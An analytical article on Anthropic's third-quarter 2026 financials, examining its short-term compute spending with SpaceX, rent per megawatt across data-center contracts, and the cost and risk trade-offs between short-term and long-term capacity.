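On November 2, 2026, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its IPO filing. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic blamed the loss primarily on the $5.0 billion of short-term compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The company said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

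Anthropic did not give the size of the premium. If the short-term compute cost 13 percent more than long-term compute, the extra cost would equal the operating loss. But without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even at the higher price.

The adjusted operating margin is a better guide, because it leaves out the donation charge and stock-based pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19 to 15 percent, largely because of the short-term compute.

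Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77 percent from the second quarter to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 percent to $17.0 billion. That spending came to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion and its quarterly compute spending by $4.3 billion. It gained about $1.26 of revenue for each additional dollar of compute, compared with an average of $2.08 in the second quarter. The additional compute still appears to have been worth buying, but the comparison is rough because some of the compute went into training models that will bring in revenue later, and some of the revenue growth would have happened anyway. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million.

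Most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX. In the third quarter, SpaceX received $5.03 billion from a client it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the two amounts are close but that neither company's filing connects them. If they are the same, Anthropic's quick capacity that quarter came mainly from very large sites that were already running.

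### Rent per megawatt

Anthropic's first contract with Nscale works out to $16.3 million per megawatt per year. Its contract with Volta for the Tydal site works out to $13.8 million per megawatt of IT load per year, or $12.5 million if the capacity includes power for cooling and other overhead. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, which covers 4.5 GW over five years for more than $300 billion, works out to at least $13.3 million per megawatt per year.

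The SpaceX rent per megawatt is harder to work out because the first contract's $1.25 billion a month covers capacity in two clusters, as Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic's share of the second cluster, Colossus 2, is not public. Dividing the full payment by the 300 MW at Colossus 1 gives $50 million per megawatt per year, which is too high.

The later total allows a better estimate of the rent per megawatt. Anthropic's two SpaceX agreements come to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered everything. Epoch AI puts the two sites' combined IT load at 1,586 MW, so Anthropic would be paying about $23 million per megawatt per year if it rented all of it. The rate would be higher if Anthropic has only part of the sites, but lower if the agreements include buildings that SpaceX has yet to finish.

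The table applies these rents to 25 MW. It also includes an estimate for the 245 MW in Louisiana. According to Parekh, Christian Okoye of the research firm Occam Edge estimates that renting the chips for that capacity would cost roughly $200 million a month at long-term rates.

| Contract or estimate | What the rent covers | Per megawatt per year | 25 MW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, Louisiana | Powered space | $1.9 million | $48 million |
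| Bitdeer to Volta, Norway | Building and services | $2.4 million | $61 million |
| Okoye's estimate, Louisiana | Chips at long-term rates | $9.8 million | $245 million |
| Oracle to OpenAI | Space and chips | At least $13.3 million | At least $333 million |
| Volta to Anthropic, Norway | Space and chips | $13.8 million | $344 million |
| Nscale to Anthropic, West Virginia | Space and chips | $16.3 million | $408 million |
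| SpaceX to Anthropic, if it has all of both sites | Space and chips | $23 million | $586 million |

The SpaceX rent is about 44 percent above Nscale's, but speed may not account for the whole difference. The contracts involve different generations of chips, and newer chips cost more per megawatt and also do more work. SpaceX's price may also reflect Anthropic's right to leave early.

None of these contracts is for a small site. A landlord with one vacant hall in London might charge more per megawatt than Hut 8 does for a whole campus, because the landlord spreads fixed costs over fewer megawatts. The table therefore shows only what 25 MW would cost on the terms of larger deals.

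### Why bare space looks so cheap

The contracts that include chips cost about six to twelve times as much per megawatt as the leases for space alone, where the tenant supplies the chips.

Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub.

Lenders also treat data centers and chips separately. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers for Anthropic, or about $10.6 million per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. Those loans do not pay for chips.

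A fair comparison adds the missing costs to the lease. Paying back Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking over five years at 10 percent interest, an assumed rate, would take about $6.9 million a year. Electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would add about $0.6 million, with some allowance for cooling. Together with Hut 8's rent of $1.9 million:

6.9 + 0.6 + 1.9 = $9.4 million per megawatt per year

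That is close to Okoye's estimate of $9.8 million and well below the Volta and Nscale prices. The difference has to cover staff, repairs, the supplier's profit and the risk that the customer leaves or fails to pay. Nscale's chips are also newer than those in Epoch AI's model and probably more expensive.

A company that leases bare space pays less than one that rents chips that are already running, but it bears the loss if its chips become outdated early. It may also have to wait longer, which is one reason to accept the higher price of renting.

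### Paying more to start sooner

Estimates that The Information collected from investors and analysts suggest that waiting for capacity is expensive. If the 245 MW in Louisiana opened a month early and ran only inference, Anthropic could earn an extra $1.3 billion or more, according to Parekh. At that rate, 25 MW would bring in about $133 million a month. Renting that much capacity, chips included, would cost $34 million a month at Nscale's price and $49 million at the estimated SpaceX price.

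A company might have to choose between renting 25 MW now at the SpaceX price and waiting for a site at Nscale's price. The SpaceX price would cost about $180 million more over a year. Each month of operation would bring in about $99 million after rent at Nscale's price, so the more expensive site would be the better choice if it opened about two months sooner.

The revenue estimate for Louisiana, which works out to $64 million a year per megawatt, is high but not implausible. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annual basis. If its capacity grew steadily from 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 to 5 GW at the end of 2026, it had about 3.7 GW in mid-quarter and earned between $18 million and $19 million a year per megawatt. Anthropic projected that training would cost more than twice as much as inference in 2026. If only a third of its capacity served customers, it earned about $56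 million a year for each megawatt that did.

Whether a site earns back its rent depends on what it is used for. At Anthropic's average revenue per megawatt across all its work, 25 MW would bring in about $465 million a year, enough to cover Nscale's rent of $408 million but not the SpaceX rent of $586 million. Paying a large premium makes sense mainly for inference that customers are already waiting for, which is also the work best suited to a small site.

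It also depends on demand exceeding supply. Extra capacity brings in little money if customers already have all they want, or if competition forces prices down. Anthropic described itself as short of compute throughout 2026, so demand probably exceeded supply that autumn. The $600 million effect of price cuts and discounts suggests that prices were already under pressure.

Preparing a hall at a small site can take months, and some larger projects might be open by then. The premium is worth paying only if the small site's capacity will be available sooner.

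### The gap between short-term and long-term capacity

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased facilities open, according to Nolan. The timing is difficult because either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May.

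Much of the capacity that might replace the SpaceX capacity is less certain. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions, such as the supplier securing funding, buildings or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors conclude that the SpaceX capacity could end before its replacement arrives.

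Anthropic warned investors in its November filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing and that "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered." Its contract with Nscale requires only best efforts to find financing. Its $34.9 billion commitment to the AI cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its building.

Opinions differ on how serious the financing problem is. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for revenue. His company SpaceX competes with neoclouds and would gain if they failed. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth, because investors will lend when a stronger company takes on part of the risk. Google, for example, has promised conditional support if the developer Fluidstack stops paying rent.

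Both could be partly right, since a new supplier without such backing may find it hard to borrow even if Google's partners do not. Volta's arrangement with Anthropic included a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, according to Forkast. A startup offering a single 25 MW site might struggle to get similar financial backing.

A contract for a year or two at a small site with power would give Anthropic some capacity if SpaceX left or a new campus opened late. But replacing the 1,586 MW at SpaceX's two sites would take about 63 deployments of 25 MW.

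### If demand slows

Long contracts are cheaper, but they commit Anthropic to paying for capacity it may not need. About $447.5 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments is for the period through 2030, and nearly all the rest is for 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amounts.

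Anthropic has $69.8 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so its revenue needs to keep growing to cover these payments and its other costs. Its fixed commitments average about $105 billion a year through 2030.

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Contracts for future work were worth only about $10.8 billion in June, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic has tried to increase these commitments by offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years.

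Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice the payments due over the following year. It could also end some of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable arrangements, though in some of them the right to terminate may belong to the supplier. Its reserves would help it through a bad year or two, but not a lasting fall in demand.

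A small deal adds little to the total risk whatever its terms. How long the company has to keep paying matters more. Six years of 25 MW at Nscale's price would cost $2.4 billion, even if Anthropic stopped needing it after two. Two years at the estimated SpaceX price, with the right to leave, would cost $1.2 billion. The flexible contract would be cheaper if Anthropic needed the capacity for less than about four years and two months.

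Buyers of short-term compute therefore pay a premium partly for the right to leave early. A small site offers that right only if its contract is short. A 15-year lease on a hall in London would be quick to start but hard to leave, and if demand for AI fell, other companies would probably be trying to give up London space too.
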